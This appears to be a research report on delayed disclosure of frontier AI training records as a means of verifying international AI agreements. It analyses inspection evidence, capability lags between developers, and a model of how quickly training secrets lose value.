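# Delayed disclosure of frontier AI training details and its use in verifying agreements

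## What is delayed disclosure, and which secrets would it expose?

Delayed disclosure is an arrangement in which an AI developer records how it trained a model, keeps the record secret for an agreed period, and then opens it to someone who checks it against a set of rules. It is proposed as a method of verification, which means satisfying one party to an agreement that another is keeping it. The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. The developer eventually discloses the training details, which are the architecture, data, methods and efficiency figures behind a model. It need not disclose the weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, since anyone who has them can run the model.

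Two leading developers publicly argued for restraint in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed a common measure of progress on which developers could base shared safety standards. Rival states have a harder problem than rival companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

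So the parties need an inspector. An inspector who sees how a developer trained a model can check whether the developer kept the rules, but may also learn how to build the model, so the company or state being inspected has good reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues would rather hide the details from the inspector, using security features in chips or devices attached to them, but they expect that violators could get around such hardware until research advances substantially. Delayed disclosure is a cruder remedy that lets the inspector see the real records, but only when they are worth less. Few authors have studied it on its own, and most conclusions about it are inferences from work on verification and on the protection of trade secrets.

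### How a developer makes a frontier model

To train a model, developers first gather text, code and other material, remove duplicates and low-quality content, and often add synthetic examples written by other models. Both the dataset and the filtering methods are secrets. Belfield (2025) says in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies often claim their datasets are commercially sensitive. They may have paid rights-holders or built their own collections, and a competitor may not know that a given dataset exists. Belfield also reports another explanation, that disclosure could reveal scraped copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

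Pretraining comes next and takes up much of the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Frontier runs occupy thousands of specialized chips, often for months. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly corrects the model's weights. This repeats over trillions of fragments. The average prediction error is called the loss.

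Much of the secret know-how concerns this stage. It includes the architecture, which is how the calculations involving the weights are arranged, the rule for correcting the weights, and methods for dividing the work among chips with limited memory. It also includes scaling laws, which are measured relations between loss and the amounts of computation, data and weights. These let a developer plan an expensive run before paying for it.

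The figures are sensitive as well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers rarely share loss data, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. When Pachocki published OpenAI's record, he conceded that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar concession in December 2026 when he revealed that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). All three disclosures were voluntary, and the people who made them judged them worthwhile despite the drawbacks.

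Post-training turns the raw predictor into a useful assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training steers it toward the kind they prefer. Other training teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. The secrets are the choice of examples, the source of the scores and the tools that make the procedure repeatable.

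The next stage is deployment, when the developer runs the model for users. Engineers keep secret their methods for cutting cost and delay, such as storing each weight with fewer digits or having a small model draft text for the large one to check. They also keep secret the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model search, call other programs and carry out multi-step tasks.

### Recipes, figures and weights

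*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, divides this know-how into groups that closely match the stages. They are training-time insights, post-training insights, and insights about inference (running a finished model) and deployment. Methods of cleaning data count as training-time insights, but raw datasets and weights do not count as insights at all. The definition also excludes published general knowledge, unless a company has packaged it in a proprietary form. Efficiency figures fit the scheme badly. A training-compute total is a measurement and reveals no technique, but a rival can use it to judge how good the hidden techniques must be, and so how hard to look for them.

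The distinction between weights and insights matters for what a delay could protect. A thief can run a model the day its weights are stolen, whereas a stolen training method provides no model but can be applied to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of human-feedback training, where an adversary who had obtained the core techniques before publication could have used them to improve every language model it trained afterwards. Using a stolen method this way requires chips, data and engineers.

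Some insights also leak more easily than others. A full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but the attention mechanism at the heart of most language models is so compact that, as participants in a RAND workshop pointed out, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This is a problem for any inspection regime, because searching inspectors as they leave can't stop them from remembering what they saw. Other insights show in a product's behavior as soon as the public can use it, so keeping them from inspectors protects little.

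### What three sample rules would require

Suppose a treaty limits training computation, bans certain training data, and requires safety tests before deployment. The inspector would have to check a different part of the record for each rule.

Take the limit first, and set it for illustration at 10²⁶ operations. Training computation follows from architecture and data, as Baker and colleagues observe. For a dense model, one in which every weight takes part in processing every fragment of text, the usual approximation is

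C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of text fragments, or tokens. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and would just pass. To check the sum, the inspector has to learn N and D, and a competitor would like to know both.

The inspector can also estimate the total number of operations by counting chips and the hours they ran. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. This method exposes much less, although the rate of useful work per chip is itself an efficiency figure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a fuller version, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and then shows that too few unexplained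 chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They suggest checking the register by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, though they call such a facility "a tall order". The rerun also requires the actual code and data.

Verifying a data ban requires more access to the developer's secrets. The inspector needs to search the dataset, or have a trusted program search it, and also needs proof that the developer trained on that dataset. Even then, a small violation may go undetected. Baker and colleagues consider their methods suitable for a rule covering a share such as 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily for one covering all of it, since training on the remainder may take little computation. A ban on a modest collection of dangerous biological data would have this problem.

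Safety tests depend far less on the recipe. The inspector needs a working model, sound tests, and evidence that the developer deploys the same model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. Current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. An inspector who obtained the weights would have the model and could also learn some of the methods used to produce it.

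The three rules therefore differ in which evidence the inspector needs at once and which could come later. The split below is an inference from these verification proposals.

| Sample rule | Needed at once | Could come later |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computation | Chip counts, hours of use, power readings | Model size, quantity of data, code and data for re-running |
| Ban on certain training data | A fixed record of the data that went in | The dataset itself, the filtering code |
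| Safety tests before deployment | Access to the model, test results, proof that the deployed model is the same one | The history of post-training, including any changes to safeguards |

The "fixed record" in the second row would be a commitment, a short cryptographic value that ties the developer to a file's current contents without revealing them. Without one, a developer with a six-month delay could use that time to rewrite its records.

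### Who receives the details

The harm from disclosing a record depends heavily on who receives it. Public disclosure reaches every competitor and every state outside the agreement and cannot be reversed, but it also lets independent researchers look for errors that officials missed. Belfield proposes that companies weigh this public benefit against commercial harm item by item, and share some matters, such as the full details of security measures, only with trusted recipients like a company's home government. Under a treaty between rivals, a home government is a poor choice of sole recipient because the other side has no reason to believe that government's assurances.

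Disclosing the details only to a rival state keeps them from everyone else, but the rival may be able to do the most harm with them. A rival with its own frontier program already has the chips and engineers to use the methods. It is also the party that most needs to be convinced that the developer is complying with the agreement.

The third possibility is a confidential inspectorate. Nuclear inspection offers a model, since the International Atomic Energy Agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through its work. But how well an inspectorate protects secrets depends on who its rules allow it to share them with. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the agency's duty as a precedent, but would have its own technical body pass everything it receives to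 both the United States and China. An American or Chinese developer that disclosed secrets to this body would in effect be disclosing them to the rival state.

Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The arrangement is something like an inspectorate within one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the plan as access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have. Because Anthropic chose to let these evaluators in, the case is weak evidence of what a state would tolerate from inspectors who answer partly to an adversary.

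### Disclosure and audit

A retrospective audit checks whether a training run followed the rules after the run has ended. The developer can disclose the details to the auditor alone, who may publish a finding and withhold the rest. For instance, when the evaluation group METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark where nonpublic evidence shaped its conclusions, so readers learn the verdict and some of its basis without seeing that evidence.

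Software might further limit who sees a developer's secrets. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could read the developer's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations, so that human inspectors would see no proprietary details. The inspectors would then have to confirm that the system reviewed the right code every time and that nobody tricked it.

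After-the-fact checking is already common in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes monitoring chips as they run from auditing declared training runs, which catches false declarations afterwards. Of the eight proposals it compares, five include some form of such auditing, by cryptographic proof or by re-running, and seven include on-site inspectors. Delayed disclosure could let a rival that has to trust an auditor this year examine the underlying record next year, which would give the auditor a reason to be careful.

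### Two clocks

The disclosure delay is the agreed time between the end of a training run and the disclosure of its details. It has to meet two conflicting demands. One is that it must be long enough for the owner of the secrets to be willing to reveal them. How long that takes depends on the secrets' shelf life, the period for which they still give the holder an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate this at anywhere from weeks to years.

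A violation has to come to light before the point of no return, after which exposure can no longer undo what the violator gained. A state that secretly trained an oversized model, for example, might use it to speed up its own weapons or AI research. Records opened two years later could prove the violation beyond doubt, but too late to reverse those gains.

A delay is workable only if the training methods become obsolete early enough to leave time for reading the records, arguing over them and responding before a violator's lead is beyond recovery. The delay starts when the training run ends, but the time left to respond starts running out when the violation occurs. With a four-month run and a six-month delay, an inspector could first see evidence of a forbidden step ten months after it happened. Faster AI progress does not clearly help either side of the bargain, since it makes old methods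 obsolete sooner but may also put a violator's lead beyond recovery sooner.

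## How quickly do training secrets lose their value?

Nobody has directly measured how long a training secret keeps its value. A developer knows when it began to use a method, but it rarely learns when a rival found the same one. Outsiders can instead measure the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put this lag at three to ten months. But a rival can match a model while knowing little about how its developer trained it, so the lag is only indirect evidence of when old training details become harmless.

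### How far behind the followers are

Most studies compare closed models, available only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months. Both figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score.

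To get the 2026 figure, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day. The test was lenient because they recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of them. If they had required its central estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Even that may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

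For a treaty, the gap between countries matters more. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers took the longest, 14 months, to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so much of the difference between seven months and three or four probably comes from how the gaps were measured. In the national comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

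In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because a benchmark stops separating models once they all do well on it. For each era, they measure the time from the first leading closed model to the first open model that beats its score. In the first era, Meta's Llama 3.1 did not overtake OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up with it. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, the Chinese developer Moonshot passed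 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

The authors conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are very few from which to infer a trend, and the last halving depends on which closed model they measure from. One choice gives 4.8 months, a little over half of the previous era's 8.5, while another gives six months, or 70% of it. They also measure only the time taken to match each era's first leading model. By the time DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI and Google had already released stronger models. Catch-up times could therefore keep falling by this measure without a follower ever matching the best models available at the time.

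Later estimates do not continue the halving. The UK's AI Security Institute did find a shorter gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. But the two newest figures, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are both close to seven months. The table also includes two estimates by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI based its DeepSeek V4 estimate on nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held out and uncontaminated. The other estimate comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

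| Source | What the researchers compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models, overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese and US models, overall | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, overall | 4 (6 by a stricter test) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
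| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open models and the first leading agents | 4.8–6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |

Estimates of how far a model lags depend on the measure used, which is clearest when several groups test the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It was 3.4 months behind on the composite index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and about six months behind by CAISI's measure. It scored as well as the American models on contest mathematics, since all of them were close to 100%. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 42%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described its coding ability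 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a more extreme case. It may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they still prefer Fable for their own work. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software vulnerabilities, while the strongest models did so on about 20. An average lag hides differences like this, and a developer that matches a rival overall may still badly want the rival's methods for one skill.

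### Why a lag is not a secret's lifetime

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gains some of the stronger model's ability without learning its architecture, data or training schedule. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

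When followers catch up by distilling stronger models, the capability lag is shorter than the time training secrets stay valuable. Buck and Anders argue in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the capability gap underestimates how far behind the algorithms of open-weight models are, because they think developers probably trained these models with a substantial amount of distillation. This seriously complicates delayed disclosure. A company that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first. If it then read that model's training record, it might be able to build the next one without waiting, so the record could be worth far more to it than a four-month lag suggests.

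A follower could also match a model by using a cruder method with more computation, which would again leave the better method secret. The leading Chinese developers do not seem to have caught up this way. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the second figure speculative. The two models score within two points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computation. Moonshot must have had good methods of its own, good outputs to copy, or both, but benchmark scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

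Independent discovery ends a secret, but it may happen well before or after the models' scores match. Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data, before Google's DeepMind published them. The paper therefore disclosed little to those two rivals, and nobody could have dated their discovery by comparing models' scores. A secret's owner may not know whether others have discovered it either. Buck has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about the training behind o1, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew of it.

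Some followers do well because they are skilled. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for the strong results of Z.ai's next model is that the company is very good at what it does, and it has worked on the same line of models since 2021. An experienced team can also reconstruct a method from fewer details, so the secrets it pursues lose their value sooner.

There is a further problem with the dates. Researchers measure lags from release to release, and a model may be months old when the public first sees it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release, Cloutier and colleagues note. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. The lag between two training runs is

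lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

If the leader waits 114 days after training to release its model and the follower waits 30, a four-month lag between releases becomes nearly seven months between the ends of training. A disclosure delay starts when training ends, so these waits also matter when choosing its length. A six-month delay on GPT-4 would have expired more than a month before anyone could buy access to the model. Buck and Anders think that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish testing them, but that a company confident of its lead could go back to waiting.

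### Computation or secret methods?

If computation produces most of a model's ability, its training record may be of little use to a rival without the chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much is due to each. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation in which the score depends on training computation, release period and developer:

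ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the number of operations, calculated as 6 × N × D. The period effect captures methods that the whole field came to share, the developer effect is the "secret sauce", and the remainder covers what is specific to one model. Each effect can be converted into a multiple of computation. Microsoft's developer effect, for example, is 1.41, so its models scored as well as a typical small developer's models would have with 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 60, times the computation.

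At the frontier, even a factor of that size was minor. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much training computation. Computation accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, and the paper's summary that it explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier is based on these figures. The added computation accounts for more than the whole improvement between the two models, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models.

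Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold over the period, with the developers' own methods contributing about as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that, among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. So a company's name is a poor guide to how valuable its records are, and two of its training runs might justify quite different delays.

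So a state short of chips could gain the most from another's efficient methods, and it would also save on research. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the computation for its V3 model's final training run, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. A rival with the finished recipe still has to pay for the final run, but can skip many of those experiments.

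There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 80–90% figure. The developer effect covers more than secret techniques, since it also includes high-quality datasets, engineering skill and the use of other companies' models as teachers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimate is so imprecise that the data are compatible with either no advantage over small developers or a very large one. The study had to use outside estimates of computation for the big closed models. Dropping those models gave similar results but also removed many of the most advanced models. The study also excluded models that reason before answering, which have since become standard.

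More recent evidence suggests that methods matter more than the amount of computation. The data put GPT-4.5's training at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The Claude models of 2026 were far more capable, yet most used under 10²⁶ operations, less than a fortieth as many. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. If that is true of the industry generally, a training record from 2026 contains more of what makes a model good than one from 2023 did.

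### What efficiency gains imply

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, has improved quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, or a halving in less than five months.

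These rates make it possible to express the size of a secret as time. If a method cuts the computation a developer needs by a factor k, and the field as a whole improves by a factor g each year, the method is worth

12 × ln k / ln g

months of average progress. At sixfold a year, a method that saves 10% of the computation is worth about three weeks. One that halves the computation is worth 4.6 months, and a tenfold saving is worth 15 months. At the older threefold rate, the last two figures would be 7.6 and 25 months. Faster progress therefore makes a secret of given size worth less time.

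But a secret can keep its value for longer than the halving time. Progress comes from many methods used together, and most of them keep working after developers add new ones. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and developers still build on it. If a secret method halves the computation a developer needs, everyone else may catch up with its old model after five months, while the method still halves the computation needed for its new model. The advantage lasts until a rival finds the method or something makes it redundant.

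### A model of shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define shelf life by the same two events: a better method supersedes the secret, or another party discovers it independently. They give no rate for either event, and nobody else seems to have measured them, so the illustration below uses invented numbers.

Take a large collection of similar secrets. Let a be the monthly rate at which better methods supersede them and b the monthly rate at which rivals rediscover them. If both rates are constant, a secret's chance of escaping supersession for t months is exp(−at), and its chance of escaping rediscovery is exp(−bt). A secret keeps its value only while it escapes both. If the two processes are independent, we can multiply the chances, and the average share of value left is

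V(t) = exp(−(a + b)t)

The half-life, the time it takes the remaining value to halve, is ln 2 / (a + b). The rates a and b are each one divided by the mean time to the corresponding event.

Suppose supersession takes 12 months on average and rediscovery takes 8. Then a + b is 1/12 + 1/8, or 0.208 a month, which gives a half-life of 3.3 months and leaves 8% of the value after a year. The half-life is much shorter than either mean because either event alone ends the advantage. If the mean times are 36 and 24 months instead, the half-life is 10 months and 43% of the value is left after a year.

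A real training record would contain both kinds of secret. The last column below shows the result if each kind makes up half of the record's initial value.

| Months elapsed | Short-lived secrets | Long-lived secrets | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 66% | 47% |
| 12 | 8% | 43% | 26% |
| 24 | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 36 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 4% |

The mixture loses half its value in 5.5 months, but the next halving takes almost seven months and the one after that more than eight. The decline slows because the short-lived secrets lose their value first, so long-lived secrets make up 84% of the remaining value after one year and 97% after two. If every halving took 5.5 months, 1% of the value would remain after three years, instead of 4%.

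Long-lived secrets matter even if they are rare. If they make up only a tenth of the starting value, the total value halves in 3.6 months, almost the same as for short-lived secrets alone. Yet after two years, the long-lived secrets account for three-quarters of the remaining value. A developer might therefore be right to refuse to show its record even if most of it is stale. Removing a few long-lived secrets from the record would affect that decision more than adding several months to the delay.

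### How far to trust the model

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that rediscovery and supersession are independent. When many laboratories work on the same problem, they are more likely both to rediscover a given trick and to find a better one, while an obscure trick may go years without either happening. The mixture already has this correlation. In the first year, 54% of its value is not superseded and 41% is not rediscovered. Multiplying those figures, as if the two were independent across the whole record, suggests that 22% avoids both, but the correct share is 26%. After two years, the same mistake gives 7% instead of 10%.

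The dependence could also run in the opposite direction, because rivals will look hardest for a method so good that nothing supersedes it, and they can tell where to look from a promising product.

Probability theory bounds the half-life even without an assumption about how the two events are related. A secret's chance of escaping both is at most the smaller of its chances of escaping each one, and at least the sum of those chances minus one. The half-life is therefore between 2.8 and 5.5 months for the short-lived secrets, compared with 3.3 under independence, and between 8.3 and 16.6 months for the long-lived ones. A wrong assumption about dependence changes the half-life by a factor of less than two, whereas moving from one kind of secret to the other triples it, so it is more useful to know which secrets are in the record than how the two processes interact.

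A larger problem is that a secret's value depends on who learns it. A method that the owner has replaced with something better may still help a rival that has neither. Suppose the rival is seven months behind, and newer methods start to reduce the secret's value to it only after those seven months. Short-lived secrets then keep 15% of their value after a year instead of 8%, and their half-life rises to 5.5 months. Long-lived secrets keep 53% instead of 43%. If the aim is to limit what the recipient learns, disclosure to a state that is far behind therefore needs a longer delay than disclosure to one that is nearly level.

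The model also counts a secret as fully lost once one rival discovers it, though other rivals may still not know it. The rates are unlikely to stay constant, either. If AI systems doubled the speed of research everywhere, both rates would double and the short-lived secrets would have a half-life of 1.7 months. Disclosure after a fixed delay would not necessarily be safer, because, as Buck and Anders observe, two months of information could represent far more during such an acceleration. If only the leading company speeds up, rivals may take as long as before to rediscover its methods, and each method could be worth more to them in the meantime.

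### Few lasting secrets, or a few worth years

Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Buck's median guess is that access to one company's private information would be about as helpful as seeing all semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. The company employees Buck asked gave a similar median. Buck and Anders doubt the value of these secrets mainly because open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less computation and worse data. Those models also reveal a good deal about current methods, although their developers still hide some details, such as the mix of training data.

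The 2.5-month figure does not measure how long training secrets keep their value, however, because Buck was asking what would help an outside researcher make AI go well. He placed most of the value in knowledge of safety practices and unreleased capabilities, and ranked algorithms last, partly because many of them have little bearing on safety. A competitor would rank the same information differently. Buck is also unusually well connected, and hears industry rumors and occasionally what appear to be leaks of important proprietary information. This supports the view that secrets escape quickly, but a foreign laboratory may not hear the same things.

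In contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that secrets can keep their value for years, and they warn that theft or leakage could let an adversary make years of AI progress in less time. Their study is about how to protect secrets, and they did not try to measure the effect of losing any particular one. Their leading examples of powerful and easily copied ideas are the transformer and training from human feedback. Researchers chose to publish both, so nobody knows how long either would have stayed secret.

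The evidence that most training details lose their value quickly is stronger than the evidence that some keep it. Followers have repeatedly matched leading models within months, and the leading companies have independently made some of the same discoveries. But this evidence is weakened by distillation, because followers can train on a leading model's outputs without learning how it was made. Any secret that is still well kept is also probably missing from the evidence. Both claims can be true, since a training record can contain many details that lose their value within a year and a few that don't.

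The method behind o1 is one of the few important secrets whose lifespan outsiders can estimate. Buck and Anders trace it, under the name Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and described its training. A public equivalent therefore appeared at least 14 months after OpenAI's first known work, but only four months after rivals could see that the approach worked. A one-year delay counted from November 2023 would have expired between the two releases, when competitors knew what to aim for but DeepSeek had not yet published a way to do it.

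## Which details stay sensitive for years?

Parts of a model's training record can stay sensitive after the model is obsolete. Developers reuse methods from one model to the next, and a rival that is far behind can learn from methods the leaders have abandoned. Armed forces may keep using an old model after its commercial successors arrive. Some records also describe buildings, security measures or disputed data, and that information does not go out of date when a better model appears.

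### Methods outlive models

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method can serve several generations of models. Last year's recipe therefore partly describes this year's. If a developer replaced 30% of its methods each year, to use a made-up figure, a one-year-old record would still describe 70% of the current recipe, and a two-year-old record about half. A rival would care more about whether the important methods are still in use than about how many are.

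Some evidence suggests that the important details are few and stay important for a long time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where past efficiency gains came from. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements cut computation by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

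The researchers found much larger gains when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. By extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold saving. The Chinchilla scaling rule saved a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted saved a factor of 2.6.

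These savings multiply to a factor of roughly 3,400, close to the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues report. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. So in 2023, a developer that knew only those two ideas would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation as one that knew everything in the reconstruction.

The study extrapolates a long way, since none of its models had more than 29 million weights. The total is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and the gap might come from better data or from many small innovations that the study missed. The study covers nothing after 2023. Both of the big ideas are public, so it cannot show whether any company is now keeping an equally important one secret. If one is, a year's delay would hardly reduce what a rival could learn from its records.

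Such a secret might also be hard to rediscover. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer may have to use a lot of computation before it knows the innovation's value. The record of a frontier run would give a rival the result of an experiment it could not afford. Notes on failures could be valuable for the same reason, since learning that a promising idea stopped working at scale can save money for anyone who might still try it, however old the notes are.

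### What an old recipe gives to different recipients

How much an old recipe helps depends on the recipient's own methods and chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment yields a better model, so the biggest spenders improve too. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first, a middling one reaches it later and an individual later still, by which time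 the large developer has usually moved on.

This simple version assumes that everyone receives new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues then relax this assumption because frontier developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that this secrecy could greatly slow smaller developers' progress, though they should still catch up in the long run if the field continues to share some advances. Disclosing a training record would have the opposite effect, improving f_a for whoever received it.

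A rough calculation shows how much the recipient matters. Let L be the number of months by which the recipient's methods trail the developer's, d the age of the recipe in months, and g the factor by which the field's efficiency improves each year. If L is greater than d, the recipe reduces the computation the recipient needs by a factor of

g^((L − d)/12)

If methods improve sixfold a year, a 12-month-old recipe doesn't help a rival whose methods are four months behind. It saves a factor of six for a developer two years behind and 36 for one three years behind. Waiting another year to disclose the recipe would eliminate the saving for the developer two years behind and reduce it to a factor of six for the one three years behind. These figures depend on the lag in methods, and distillation can hide part of that lag.

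The calculation also assumes that a better recipe helps everyone by the same factor, whatever their computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues doubt this. For very small models, they put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at under a hundredfold, far below their estimate for large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme form of the same pattern with the equation

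C = min(A, T) × T

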